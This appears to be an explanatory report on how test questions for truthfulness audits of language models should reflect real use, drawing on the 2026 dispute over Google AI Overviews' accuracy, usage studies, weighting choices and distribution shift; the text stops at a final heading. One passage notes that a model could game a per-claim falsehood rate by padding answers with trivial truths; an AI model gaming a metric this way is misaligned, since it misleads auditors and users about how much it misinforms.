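# Choosing test questions that represent real use in truthfulness audits of language models

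## What a truthfulness audit measures and why its questions matter

A truthfulness audit measures how often a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots and search engine summaries, states things that are false. An auditor asks the model a set of questions, checks the answers against evidence, and reports a falsehood rate, which is the share of claims or answers that turned out to be false. This rate describes only the questions the auditor asked, but most readers want to know how often the model gives its users false answers. How well the rate estimates this depends on how closely the test questions resemble the ones users ask.

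### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

A public dispute in 2026 concerned that step. Since 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes from web pages, above the links on many search pages. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure their accuracy. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the overviews were right about nine times out of ten. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers) from the AI company OpenAI, and ran 4,326 Google searches in each of two rounds. The Star's syndicated copy of the article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), says that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch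 to Gemini 3.

The reporters then scaled the error rate up to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Other outlets showed their calculations, which were based on the same test. TechSpot applied an error rate of one in ten to every search and got more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, used 9%, assumed that half of all searches show an overview, and got about 616 million a day, or roughly 26 million an hour, which is less than half of TechSpot's figure.

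Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, and a spokesperson, Ned Adriance, added: "It doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." Oumi gave a reasonable answer to the first objection: Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a fact-checked version that Google built from about a quarter of the questions. This doesn't address Adriance's objection, because the questions in the fact-checked version still come from SimpleQA.

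The second complaint can be right even if 91% accurately measures how overviews handle SimpleQA questions. Those questions are short, each has a single answer, and OpenAI kept only ones that at least one AI model had failed, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. People also use Google to compare two lamps or look up a symptom, and the overviews may do better or worse on such searches. Google's objection is a reason to doubt that 9% is the error rate in ordinary use, but it doesn't support any particular lower number. For *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz put the objection to Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University. Sap called it "somewhat valid" and worried most about wrong answers on health, which are hard to study without knowing what people type. In the same article,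 the computer scientist David Bader complained that Google had published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

The multiplication, however, fails in two places. The more obvious problem is that many searches show no overview, and the share that do depends heavily on which searches a researcher studies. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the real searches of a panel of US adults in March 2025 and found overviews on about 18%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries a year later and found them on 13.7%. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, tested several sets of queries and found shares from 8.1% to 94.6%. The table below keeps the 5 trillion searches and the 9% error rate fixed and changes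 only this share.

| Searches examined | Source | Share with an overview | Implied wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search, by assumption | TechSpot | 100% | 51 million |
| Complex questions from Reddit | Grossman and colleagues | 94.6% | 49 million |
| A broad set of real user queries | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% | 26 million |
| A panel of US adults | Chapekis and colleagues | 18% | 9 million |
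| Trending queries, spring 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 7 million |
| Trending queries, separate sample | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% | 4 million |

Some of the spread is due to timing, since Google was expanding the feature throughout 2025 and the panel's 18% is probably too low for 2026. Even so, two samples of real users' queries differ almost threefold. Whichever share from the table is used, the multiplication is also flawed because the press took the 9% from SimpleQA questions and applied it to overviews on every other subject.

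### From questions to a rate

In a typical audit, the auditor decides which use of the system the result should describe, obtains questions, puts them to the system, splits the answers into checkable statements, checks them, and computes a rate. Each step can distort the result, including those that seem routine.

Oumi says its software opened a browser, typed in a question and took a screenshot of the overview if one appeared. If none did, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the passages that the overview cited. A language model, GPT-5, compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and a second model, Oumi's own, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. People checked a small sample of both models' verdicts. Oumi assessed only overviews for which it could locate every cited passage, so the 91% describes those overviews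 and not necessarily all 4,326 searches. If the excluded overviews were less accurate, the true figure for SimpleQA questions is somewhat lower. Google may also write a different overview for the same query seconds later, so an audit samples answers as well as questions.

The last step, computing a rate, requires choosing a unit, either the claim or the answer. A claim-level falsehood rate is the share of claims that are false. An answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one serious error. If one answer makes twenty claims, one of them badly wrong, and another makes a single claim that is also badly wrong, then two of the 21 claims are false. The claim-level rate is just under 10%, while the answer-level rate is 100%.

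Real data show a similar gap. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages the overview cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, but only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The first rate doesn't determine the second, which also depends on how the failures are distributed. With about thirteen claims per overview, an 11% failure rate would leave only about 22% of overviews fully supported if failures were independent. The actual share was nearly twice that because the failures cluster in certain overviews. Some unsupported claims may still be true, since a cited page can omit a true statement, and the researchers excluded social media pages that might have supported some of them.

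Oumi's 91% doesn't quite fit either definition. It is the share of overviews that contained the right answer to the question asked. An overview that named the right year would pass even if it got three other facts wrong, and one that left out the answer would fail even if everything in it were true. When Oumi also required the cited passages to support every claim, the share that passed fell to 39%.

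### Population, frame and sample

Survey researchers have long had words for the trouble Google was pointing at, and they carry over to audits with little change.

The *target population* is the real use that the result is meant to describe. For the overviews, it might be every AI Overview that Google showed to users in the United States in March 2026. Every Google search would be too broad, because most of the errors that the press calculated came from searches that may have shown no overview.

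The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the auditor draws questions. Xu and colleagues used the trending queries that Google publishes each day under nineteen topic headings. This is a sensible choice for outsiders because the list is public and the queries come from real people.

*Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes things that do not belong to it. Trending queries are those that many people suddenly start searching for, so they leave out routine searches, such as one about a rash. Over forty days in the spring of 2026, at the height of college basketball, sports made up 51% of the sample and health 0.5%. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not reflect the full range of searches, especially rarer ones. SimpleQA also has the opposite problem, since it may well include questions that nobody has ever searched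 for on Google.

Sampling more questions of the same kind does not show the error rate on other kinds. If Oumi had scored all 4,326 searches, chance alone would have moved its 9% error rate by less than one percentage point either way, but that margin covers only random variation among questions like SimpleQA's.

A sample is *representative* if its falsehood rate estimates the rate in the target population, either directly or after the auditor applies known weights. For example, an auditor might draw 500 health questions and 500 sports questions from a log in which sports questions are nine times as common. The auditor can still estimate the log's falsehood rate by counting each sports result nine times as heavily.

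The panel behind the 18% figure is about as close as outsiders have come to a representative sample of searches. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied 900 adults from a panel that a survey firm had recruited by sampling home addresses, so people could be selected whether or not they volunteer for online studies. The participants installed tracking software and made 91,121 visits to Google search pages in one month. The sample still misses people who refuse tracking and searches on devices without the software. When Pew published findings from these searches in July 2025, Google also dismissed them, citing a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google may be right, but outsiders can't check without access to its full record of searches.

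### The falsehood rate in use

The link between test results and real use comes down to one formula. Sort all use into kinds of question, numbered 1 to K. Let s stand for a kind's share of use, so that the shares add up to 1, and let e stand for the falsehood rate on that kind. The falsehood rate in use, R, is then

R = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s_K e_K

R, the error rate in use, weights the error rate for each kind of question by how often people ask that kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that obscure facts make up 10% of use and the model gets 9% of those answers wrong, that health makes up 20% with 6% wrong, and that everyday practical questions make up the other 70% with 2% wrong. Then R is 0.9% + 1.2% + 1.4%, or 3.5%. An audit that asked only about obscure facts would correctly report 9% for those questions, but that is more than twice R. If the error rate on practical questions were 12%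 instead, R would be 10.5%, and the same audit's 9% would understate it. Google's critics and its spokesperson were in effect arguing over terms of this sum that nobody outside the company could fill in.

Error rates and query shares both vary a good deal in practice. Xu and colleagues found that the unsupported share of claims ran from about 5% in health to about 14% in shopping, after they excluded queries on topics like the weather, where the cited pages had changed before anyone could check them. The shares used as weights must also match what the audit is measuring. Queries phrased as questions made up under 8% of searches in the same study but 36% of overviews, because Google answered 65% of them with an overview, against 9.5% of other queries. An auditor who weighted by searches would give question-form queries less than a quarter of the influence they should have on a rate for overviews.

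### Where the idea of a certificate comes from

An audit can be published as journalism or used as the basis for a formal assurance. The proposal to certify AI systems as truthful comes largely from Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They note that social norms and laws, such as those against fraud and perjury, hold people to some standard of truthfulness, and argue that AI systems can be held to more precise standards. Because judging whether a machine lied would mean settling what it believed and intended, they propose assessing the falsehoods themselves, especially those a system could reasonably have avoided. Independent bodies would test systems before and after release. A developer could voluntarily seek a certificate, and the certifier could withdraw it if the system later fell short.

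The certifier would vouch that the system's falsehood rate, on inputs like those it meets in deployment, stays below a stated level. *Truthful AI* considers counting falsehoods per claim, per question or per conversation, and notes that developers could game the per-claim rate by having a model pad its answers with trivial truths, which lowers the rate without reducing how much the model misinforms people. The requirement that test inputs represent deployment is there from the start, but it is much harder to meet than to state.

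*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raises a different problem, which is that a certifier has no direct access to the truth. It can only require that statements look credible to its own checking process, and developers who want the certificate will aim to satisfy that process, which may or may not bring them closer to the truth. The author prefers the term "credible AI", mainly because it makes for clearer thinking and discussion, and adds that it would probably invite less misplaced trust. This seems right as a point about wording, and it suggests that an honest certificate would make a narrow claim, such as "In English-language conversations with this model in the United States during June, no more than 2% of answers contained a serious error, in the judgment of these reviewers." The part before the number describes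 a target population, which someone has to choose before drawing any questions.

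## Deciding whose use the certificate covers

Even if a certificate covers only English-language conversations in the United States in June, the auditor must still decide what to count, which products and customers to include, and what to do with requests that have no checkable answer. A model can pass under one set of choices and fail under another with the same answers.

### Counting questions and counting people

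Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety light users ask one factual question each, and 4% of their answers are false. Ten heavy users ask fifty questions each, and 10% of their answers are false. Of the 590 answers, about 53.6 are false (3.6 from light users and 50 from heavy users), or 9.1%. An auditor who calculates each user's rate and then averages the 100 rates gets (90 × 4% + 10 × 10%) ÷ 100, or 4.6%. If the limit is 5%, the model passes only when the auditor averages over users rather than questions.

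| Calculation | Result | Public question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers as a share of all answers | 9.1% | How many of the chatbot's answers are false? |
| Average of each user's own falsehood rate | 4.6% | What share of false answers does the average user get? |
| Users with at least one false answer, as a share of all users | 13.5% | How many people get a false answer at some point? |

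If errors are independent, as the last row assumes, a heavy user has a 99.5% chance of at least one false answer in fifty. A regulator concerned with how much false information circulates needs the 9.1% figure. The 4.6% figure suits a consumer group that wants to describe the average customer's experience. For someone who plans to try the chatbot once, the light users' 4% is more useful than any figure in the table.

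Light and heavy users ask different things. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, during 2024. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer and 8.9% among those active on 26 or more, while travel fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. Heavy users also completed their tasks more often, as judged by a language model. That measure is weak because two human readers agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both checked, and the researchers treat it mainly as a sign of how concrete the request was. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported a similar result in March. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about four percentage points more often than newer users, after adjustments for task, model and country.

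Neither study measured falsehoods. If false answers follow the same pattern, heavy users get fewer of them, and the rate per question would be lower than the rate per user, the reverse of the invented example.

Auditors can also count use by message or by conversation, and the two can give different results. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot and took one message from each. A message in a two-message conversation was therefore twenty times as likely to be selected as one in a forty-message conversation. OpenAI's regular release of usage statistics, Signals, now samples uniformly over messages, and OpenAI says in *Download data and methodology* that some reported shares differ as a result. If errors are more frequent in long conversations, an audit that took one message per conversation would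 understate the falsehood rate per message.

A message also may not be a single, complete question. "10 more" makes sense only after an earlier request for ideas, so the ChatGPT researchers gave their classifier up to ten preceding messages as context. Another message may contain three factual questions. The unit is hardest to define for agents, programs that carry out a job in many steps. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into smaller calls to the developer interface (the channel through which other software uses the model), and Anthropic's classifier labeled these calls as distinct tasks. An audit that counted calls could therefore give one afternoon of coding as much weight as all the questions from an office.

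### How much each falsehood should count

The case for weighting by questions asked is that it counts every answer once, so the rate can be scaled up to a total, which the press wanted for Google. The objection is that a few people can determine the result. In the example above, ten users supply 85% of the questions. If they were lawyers using the chatbot all day, the certificate would mostly cover legal research.

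Weighting by people affected removes that dominance, and it suits a public body that owes each citizen equal protection. Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages both ways from the same group of about 130,000 ChatGPT users, once in proportion to how much each person wrote and once with at most six messages per person. But when each person has equal weight, a question from someone who asked fifty counts a fiftieth as much as a question from someone who asked only one, although the heavy user may rely on the chatbot far more. A developer could pass while giving its most dependent customers one false answer in ten. Companies also count accounts, not people. OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, so one person can appear several times. The logs also omit affected people who never used the chatbot, such as colleagues who receive a report it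 drafted.

The third option is to weight errors by possible harm, since a wrong drug dose can injure someone and a wrong football score rarely does. But there is no agreed way to decide how much more a harmful error should count. Suppose health makes up 10% of questions, with 4% answered falsely, and sports the other 90%, with 1% answered falsely. The unweighted error rate is 1.3%. If a health error counts ten times as much as a sports error, the weighted rate is 2.6%, and if it counts a hundred times as much, 3.8%. With a limit of 2%, the model passes on the unweighted rate and fails on both weighted rates, so whoever chooses the multiplier can decide the result. Readers also can't interpret the weighted rate as the share of answers that are false.

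An auditor could account for the difference in stakes without a multiplier by reporting separate falsehood rates for health, law and money, each with its own limit. The rate per question is a good headline figure because it is the easiest to interpret and scale up, provided that the auditor publishes the average per user beside it. A large gap between the two would show that some group of users fares much worse than another.

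### Which products and customers

The same company often serves very different uses under one name. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were for work, down from 47% a year earlier. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the work share at 82% to 89% for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that companies buy for their staff. Suppose a model gave false answers to 3% of work questions and 1.5% of others. Its overall rate would be 1.9% with the mix on consumer ChatGPT and about 2.8% if 85% of questions were for work. Under a 2% limit, the model would pass with the first mix and fail with the second, even though its error rate on each type of question was the same.

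Whether an account is business or consumer doesn't reliably show whether it is used for work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers administer centrally, and its data leave out employees who use personal accounts, other plans or the developer interface. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) excluded business accounts from its study of Microsoft's consumer Copilot and still found work and career among the top topics on desktop computers. In the enterprise data, early-career workers send many more messages than senior staff, so a rate per question for a firm reflects its junior employees' use more than its executives'.

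Paying customers may also use a different model from everyone else. Anthropic found that people with paid Claude.ai accounts used Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Customers use the stronger model for harder work, so it could have a higher falsehood rate in use even if it would do better on any given question. An auditor certifying "Claude" has to state whether the certificate covers one model or the mixture that customers receive.

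Settings also matter. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to models from four companies through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. On the prompts that triggered a search, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 out of 5 for factuality, against 2.81 with search switched off. Claude scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). These scores are rough, since the judge came within one point of human ratings only about 70% of the time, but how a model searches clearly depends on the setup. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. Grok and DeepSeek sent several searches at once in their consumer apps but only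 one at a time through the developer interface. An auditor who tests through that interface has therefore not tested the app, so the certificate should name the product, the search setting and the version of the standing instructions.

The large usage studies show how hard it would be to assemble a complete picture of any one company's traffic:

| Use studied | Source | Sampling rule | Left out |
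|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024 to June 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues | One message from each of 1.1 million conversations | Declared under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of training, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, business and education plans |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, July 2024 to December 2025 | OpenAI | 100,000 a month, uniform over messages | Declared under-18s, opt-outs, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, enterprise plans |
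| ChatGPT Enterprise, about six months after each firm adopted it | Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues | 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations | Personal accounts, developer interface, other plans, firms without usable job titles |
| Consumer Copilot, January to September 2025 | Costa-Gomes and colleagues | About 144,000 conversations a day | Enterprise and school accounts |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, one week in February 2026 | Counts and colleagues | One prompt from each of 175,274 conversations | Schools and universities, data under EU storage rules, use directly inside documents and emails |
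| Bing Copilot, April to September 2024 | Hicke and Tomlinson | About 1,000 conversations a day, plus full histories of 11,905 users | Non-English interfaces, likely bots, anyone active in the previous three months |
| Claude.ai and developer interface, 5 to 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | 1 million conversations | Developer traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |

Some of these rules suit the researchers' purposes but would mislead an auditor who borrowed the data. Hicke and Tomlinson selected about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 49, and about 250 with more than 49. The sample works well for comparing groups, but heavy users are rare, so its overall average describes neither the typical user nor the typical conversation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues took roughly the same number of conversations every day. If traffic rose during the year, conversations from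 the quieter early months count for more than they should. Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, adjusted their weights for the number of messages sent each day.

OpenAI now updates its consumer figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans through September 2026. It leaves out enterprise use and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. An auditor can't correct this by adding the Enterprise study, because that study measures each firm at a fixed point after adoption rather than measuring all firms in the same month.

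### Languages, countries and dates

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). An English-only certificate may therefore be accurate and still exclude most of the people who see the badge. OpenAI assigns each person one main language, but many people use two, so an audit should assign a language to each conversation instead. Location raises a similar problem. Counts and colleagues had no access to data that Microsoft must keep within the EU, so their figures would be a poor basis for a certificate aimed at European customers.

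The date has a large effect on what people ask a model. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a study with hourly data. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of Claude chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about medicine and investments. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a model that is poor at tax law would look worse in mid-April than in May. Anthropic's earlier reports used samples of about a week, and the timing affected their results too. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

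A sample spread over a whole year averages out seasonal changes in use, but the company will probably have replaced the model before the year ends. A month is more practical, as long as the certificate names the month and nobody applies the figure to the rest of the year. Use also changes in ways that seasons don't explain. On Bing Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks within six months.

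### Requests with no checkable answer

Many messages to a chatbot don't ask for facts. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages into "asking" for information or advice (49%), "doing", where the user wants something produced (40%), and "expressing" (11%), which includes greetings and feelings. If an audit counts all of them, poems and replies to "thank you" count as answers without errors. Suppose 60 of 100 answers contain something checkable and three of those have a serious error. The error rate is 3% of all answers and 5% of checkable ones. The 5% is the better figure for a truthfulness certificate, because an increase in small talk can't lower it.

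The three categories don't show which messages to keep. A request to draft a report counts as "doing", but the report may be full of factual claims. Someone who complains about a doctor is "expressing", but the reply may include a false statement about medicine. About two-thirds of writing requests on ChatGPT ask it to change text that the user supplied, and errors already in that text are the user's. For these requests, a reasonable rule would count only the claims that the model adds or alters.

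The auditor should also decide whether a question belongs in the test based on the request alone, before seeing any answer. Otherwise, a vague reply to a hard medical question would remove that question from the test. If the question stays in, the audit counts the vague reply as an answer with no error and can separately report how often the model avoided answering.

### Cases that test the definition

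An unreleased model has no users, so its certificate can only be a forecast. The auditor may want to cover all the questions people ask in the three months after launch, but nobody can sample those in advance. Auditors usually have the new model answer messages that people sent to its predecessor instead, as in deployment simulation. The certificate should then describe what the auditor tested, for example "questions that users asked the previous model in June". It should lapse unless a second audit after launch confirms the result.

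The forecast can fail because people change what they ask when a product improves. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a spike in April after OpenAI added new image tools. The share reached 7.8% after another image model came out in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Users might likewise ask harder factual questions if the answers improved. Suppose a new model cuts the falsehood rate on easy questions from 2% to 1.5% and on hard ones from 10% to 8%, and users respond by raising the share of hard questions from 10% to 40%. The overall rate rises from 2.8% to 4.1%, although the model improved on both kinds. Testing both models on a fixed set of questions would show the improvement, but the certificate should be based on a fresh sample because it covers the answers users now get.

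How quickly the mix of uses changes depends partly on whether existing users change their habits or new people arrive, and the evidence conflicts on which matters more. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Bing Copilot users barely changed and that newcomers with different habits drove the overall trend. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work on ChatGPT mainly to changes among people who had already joined. They may both be right, since they studied different products and measures, and the mix within a group of people who signed up together can change because some of them stop using the product. OpenAI's June 2026 figures show that users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months, but that count is cumulative, so it could not fall. The variety of Bing Copilot users' tasks narrowed by 10% to 30% over time. An auditor who can't tell which kind of change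 to expect should repeat the audit often, and soon after any large influx of users.

Automated traffic should have a separate certificate, with use counted per finished document or decision rather than per call. Hicke and Tomlinson removed likely bots from the Copilot data, which makes sense for a study of people. But much of the traffic on a developer interface is automated by design, and some of it matters a great deal. Anthropic reports growing use of Claude there for sales outreach and for monitoring financial markets, where a false statement may reach a customer or influence a trade. An audit that discarded this traffic would miss such errors, while one that pooled it with the questions people type would let millions of near-identical calls swamp those questions.

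People who opt out of letting a company train on their conversations are still its users and can still receive false answers. The consumer ChatGPT studies exclude these users' conversations, along with conversations that users deleted, and both kinds may well contain more sensitive questions than average. Suppose that opted-out users ask 10% of all questions and get false answers to 6% of them, while everyone else gets 1.8%. The overall rate is 2.2%, but an audit of the available conversations would find 1.8% and wrongly pass the model at a limit of 2%. Auditors are right to respect the opt-out, but opted-out users still belong to the population that the certificate describes. If the auditor has no other evidence about these users, the certificate should state that it doesn't cover them.

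The same applies to minors, and companies often don't know which users are minors. Chatterji and colleagues dropped users who gave their age as under 18, which leaves in any teenager who gave a false age or none. OpenAI's methodology page for Signals describes its rule both as covering accounts with a declared age of at least 18 and as excluding users who report being younger. Only the second would include accounts with no declared age. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of ChatGPT messages even without the declared minors, and schoolwork is probably a larger part of what teenagers ask. A certificate based on such data can cover only accounts not identified as belonging to minors, so a school deciding whether to give the chatbot to fourteen-year-olds would need a separate test.

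## How a mismatch between test questions and real use biases the result

Once the auditor has defined the use that a certificate covers, each kind of question should be as common in the test as it is in that use. This is rarely the case, and a short calculation shows how much the mismatch changes the result.

### The size of the bias

As before, s is a kind of question's share of use, e is the falsehood rate on that kind, and R is the falsehood rate in use. Let t be the same kind's share of the test and T the rate that the audit finds. Both R and T add up the same falsehood rates, but R weights them by s and T weights them by t. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

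T − R = (t₁ − s₁)e₁ + (t₂ − s₂)e₂ + … + (t_K − s_K)e_K

Suppose people mostly ask a chatbot for simple facts, sometimes ask about health, and occasionally ask about obscure subjects, but most of the test questions are about obscure subjects.

| Kind of question | Share of use | Share of test | Difference (points) | Falsehood rate | Contribution to bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 60% | 20% | −40 | 2% | −0.8 |
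| Health | 30% | 20% | −10 | 8% | −0.8 |
| Obscure subjects | 10% | 60% | +50 | 30% | +15.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | | +13.4 |

The true rate is 6.6%, but the audit gives 20%, about three times too high, even if the auditor judges every answer correctly. A test made up only of simple facts would give 2%, which is too low by a similar factor. An auditor can also get the right rate by luck. A test with 23% simple facts, 77% health questions and no obscure questions would give 6.6%, because the extra errors on health questions happen to replace the missing errors on obscure ones.

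A mismatch can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a competitor gives false answers to 4% of simple questions, 9% of health questions and 20% of obscure ones. Its rate of false answers in real use is 7.1%, slightly worse than the first model's 6.6%. On the test, its rate is 14.6% and the first model's is 20%, so a buyer who relied on the audit would choose the model that gives false answers more often in real use.

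### A limit on the gap

An auditor who knows the two mixes can put an upper limit on the bias without knowing the exact falsehood rate for each kind of question. In the example, turning the real mix into the test mix means replacing 50 of every 100 questions, with 50 obscure questions taking the place of 40 simple ones and 10 health ones. Statisticians call this fraction the total variation distance, D. It is half the sum of the differences in share, ignoring their signs: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

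Replacing one question with another can change the chance of a false answer by no more than the spread between the highest and lowest falsehood rates, here 30% − 2%, or 28 points. The whole gap therefore can't exceed

D × (highest e − lowest e) = 0.5 × 28 = 14 points.

The actual gap of 13.4 points comes close because most of the replaced questions were the easiest kind and all the new ones are the hardest kind. Out of every hundred questions, forty were replaced with ones 28 points riskier and ten with ones 22 points riskier, which adds 11.2 and 2.2 points to the gap.

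To guarantee a bias of at most one point with the same spread, the auditor would need a D of at most 1/28, so the test and real use could differ in fewer than four questions per hundred. A smaller spread makes this requirement easier to meet. Xu and colleagues found that the unsupported share of claims in AI Overviews differed by about nine points between topics, so with a D of 0.5, a wrong topic mix could move that rate by at most about 4.5 points. This limit holds only if the test questions within each topic are as hard as the real ones, because broad topics include both easy and hard questions.

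### Reweighting and its two conditions

If the auditor knows the real shares, the simplest correction is to reweight the results. Each result counts s/t times, so in the example a simple question counts three times, a health question one and a half times and an obscure question one-sixth of a time. The reweighted rate is 6.6%, which matches the rate in real use. Reweighting makes the estimate slightly less precise. With 1,000 test questions, the margin for chance variation is about 1.7 points either way, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 questions drawn at random from real use.

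Reweighting works only if every kind of real question appears in the test. If the test had no health questions, the auditor could rescale the weights of the other two kinds to fill the gap and would estimate an error rate of 6.0%, which looks close to the true rate. But the estimate would still be 6.0% if the model got 20% of health questions wrong, which would make the true rate 10.2%. The auditor would know only that the other kinds contribute 4.2 percentage points and that health adds between 0 and 30.

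The test questions within each kind must also be as hard as the real ones. Suppose the model gives false answers to 30% of the obscure questions in the test but only 15% of those that people ask. The true rate is then 1.2% + 2.4% + 1.5%, or 5.1%, but reweighting still gives 6.6%. The auditor can detect this error only by checking answers to some real questions about obscure subjects. SimpleQA doesn't meet this requirement because its questions were selected to be hard.

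The error left after reweighting is the sum, across all kinds of question, of each kind's share of use times the difference in difficulty between its test questions and real ones. For the obscure questions, that is 10% × 15 points, or 1.5 points. A difference of only 2.5 points on simple facts would add just as much error, because people ask six times as many of them. Auditors therefore need to match difficulty most closely for the most common questions, even though models rarely get them wrong.

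A test can differ from real use in its topics, the wording and context of its questions, the number of turns in a conversation, and the product's settings. Reweighting the questions works best for differences in topic. The other differences mostly change how often the model errs on a given topic, and reweighting by topic doesn't correct for that.

### Topic mix

Test builders often choose topics according to the material they have. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,066 questions about British government services. The researchers copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website, and had a language model write nine questions for each, so a page about a rare permit supplies as many questions as one about income tax. They write that the uneven topic shares reflect the site's structure "rather than sampling bias". But an auditor who used those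 shares to estimate how often citizens get false answers would still have a biased estimate, unless each topic's share of the pages matched its share of the questions people ask.

Visits to each page would probably make better weights, although people may turn to a chatbot for the topics that the website explains badly. Weighting narrow subtopics separately also requires a large test. The questions cover 139 subtopics, so a test of 1,000 questions spread evenly would have about seven per subtopic, too few to distinguish a 2% falsehood rate from a 10% rate.

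Providers sometimes publish the share of real conversations that concern a single topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share above 5% on Election Day. If a third of the answers in these conversations were false, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall falsehood rate in the ordinary week and at least 1.7 points on Election Day. A test made up only of election questions can be valuable for voters, but its result is a poor estimate of the overall rate on most days of the year.

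### Differences between users, places and months

Requests differ in more than topic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares whole collections of requests from different months, user groups and regions. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening messages of English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They sorted the messages into twelve periods, eight groups of users (by how early they joined and how much they wrote) and nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

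The researchers measured similarity mainly with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they have little in common. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against one another. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. The researchers also read 90 pairs of typical messages and found that later requests tended to be longer and more exact about format, heavy users often reused a template, and requests from different regions reflected local culture and sometimes English as a second language.

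To find out whether these differences matter, the researchers trained 81 small models to imitate the OpenAI models' replies to requests from particular periods, groups or places. In 192 settings, they compared a model trained on one set of requests with a model trained on requests like those in the test, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

| Difference between training and test requests | Comparisons lost by the mismatched model | Comparisons won |
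|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The mismatched model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons, which the paper describes as a large drop in performance. This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or a rate of falsehoods, because a model can lose a comparison with a reply that is true but less helpful. For periods the comparisons were fairly even.

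The results for user groups are harder to explain, because the groups' requests were more alike than those from different periods, yet the mismatched models lost almost every comparison. Part of the reason may be that both models in the comparisons over time trained on requests from some of the same early months, while the models trained on different groups shared no requests. Heavy users' templates may also have given the matched model practice on near-copies of the test requests. The loss rates therefore probably overstate what would happen to a large general-purpose model. The similarity scores are more useful to an auditor, because they show that requests from one region can be a poor substitute for requests from another even when both are in English.

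### Wording and missing context

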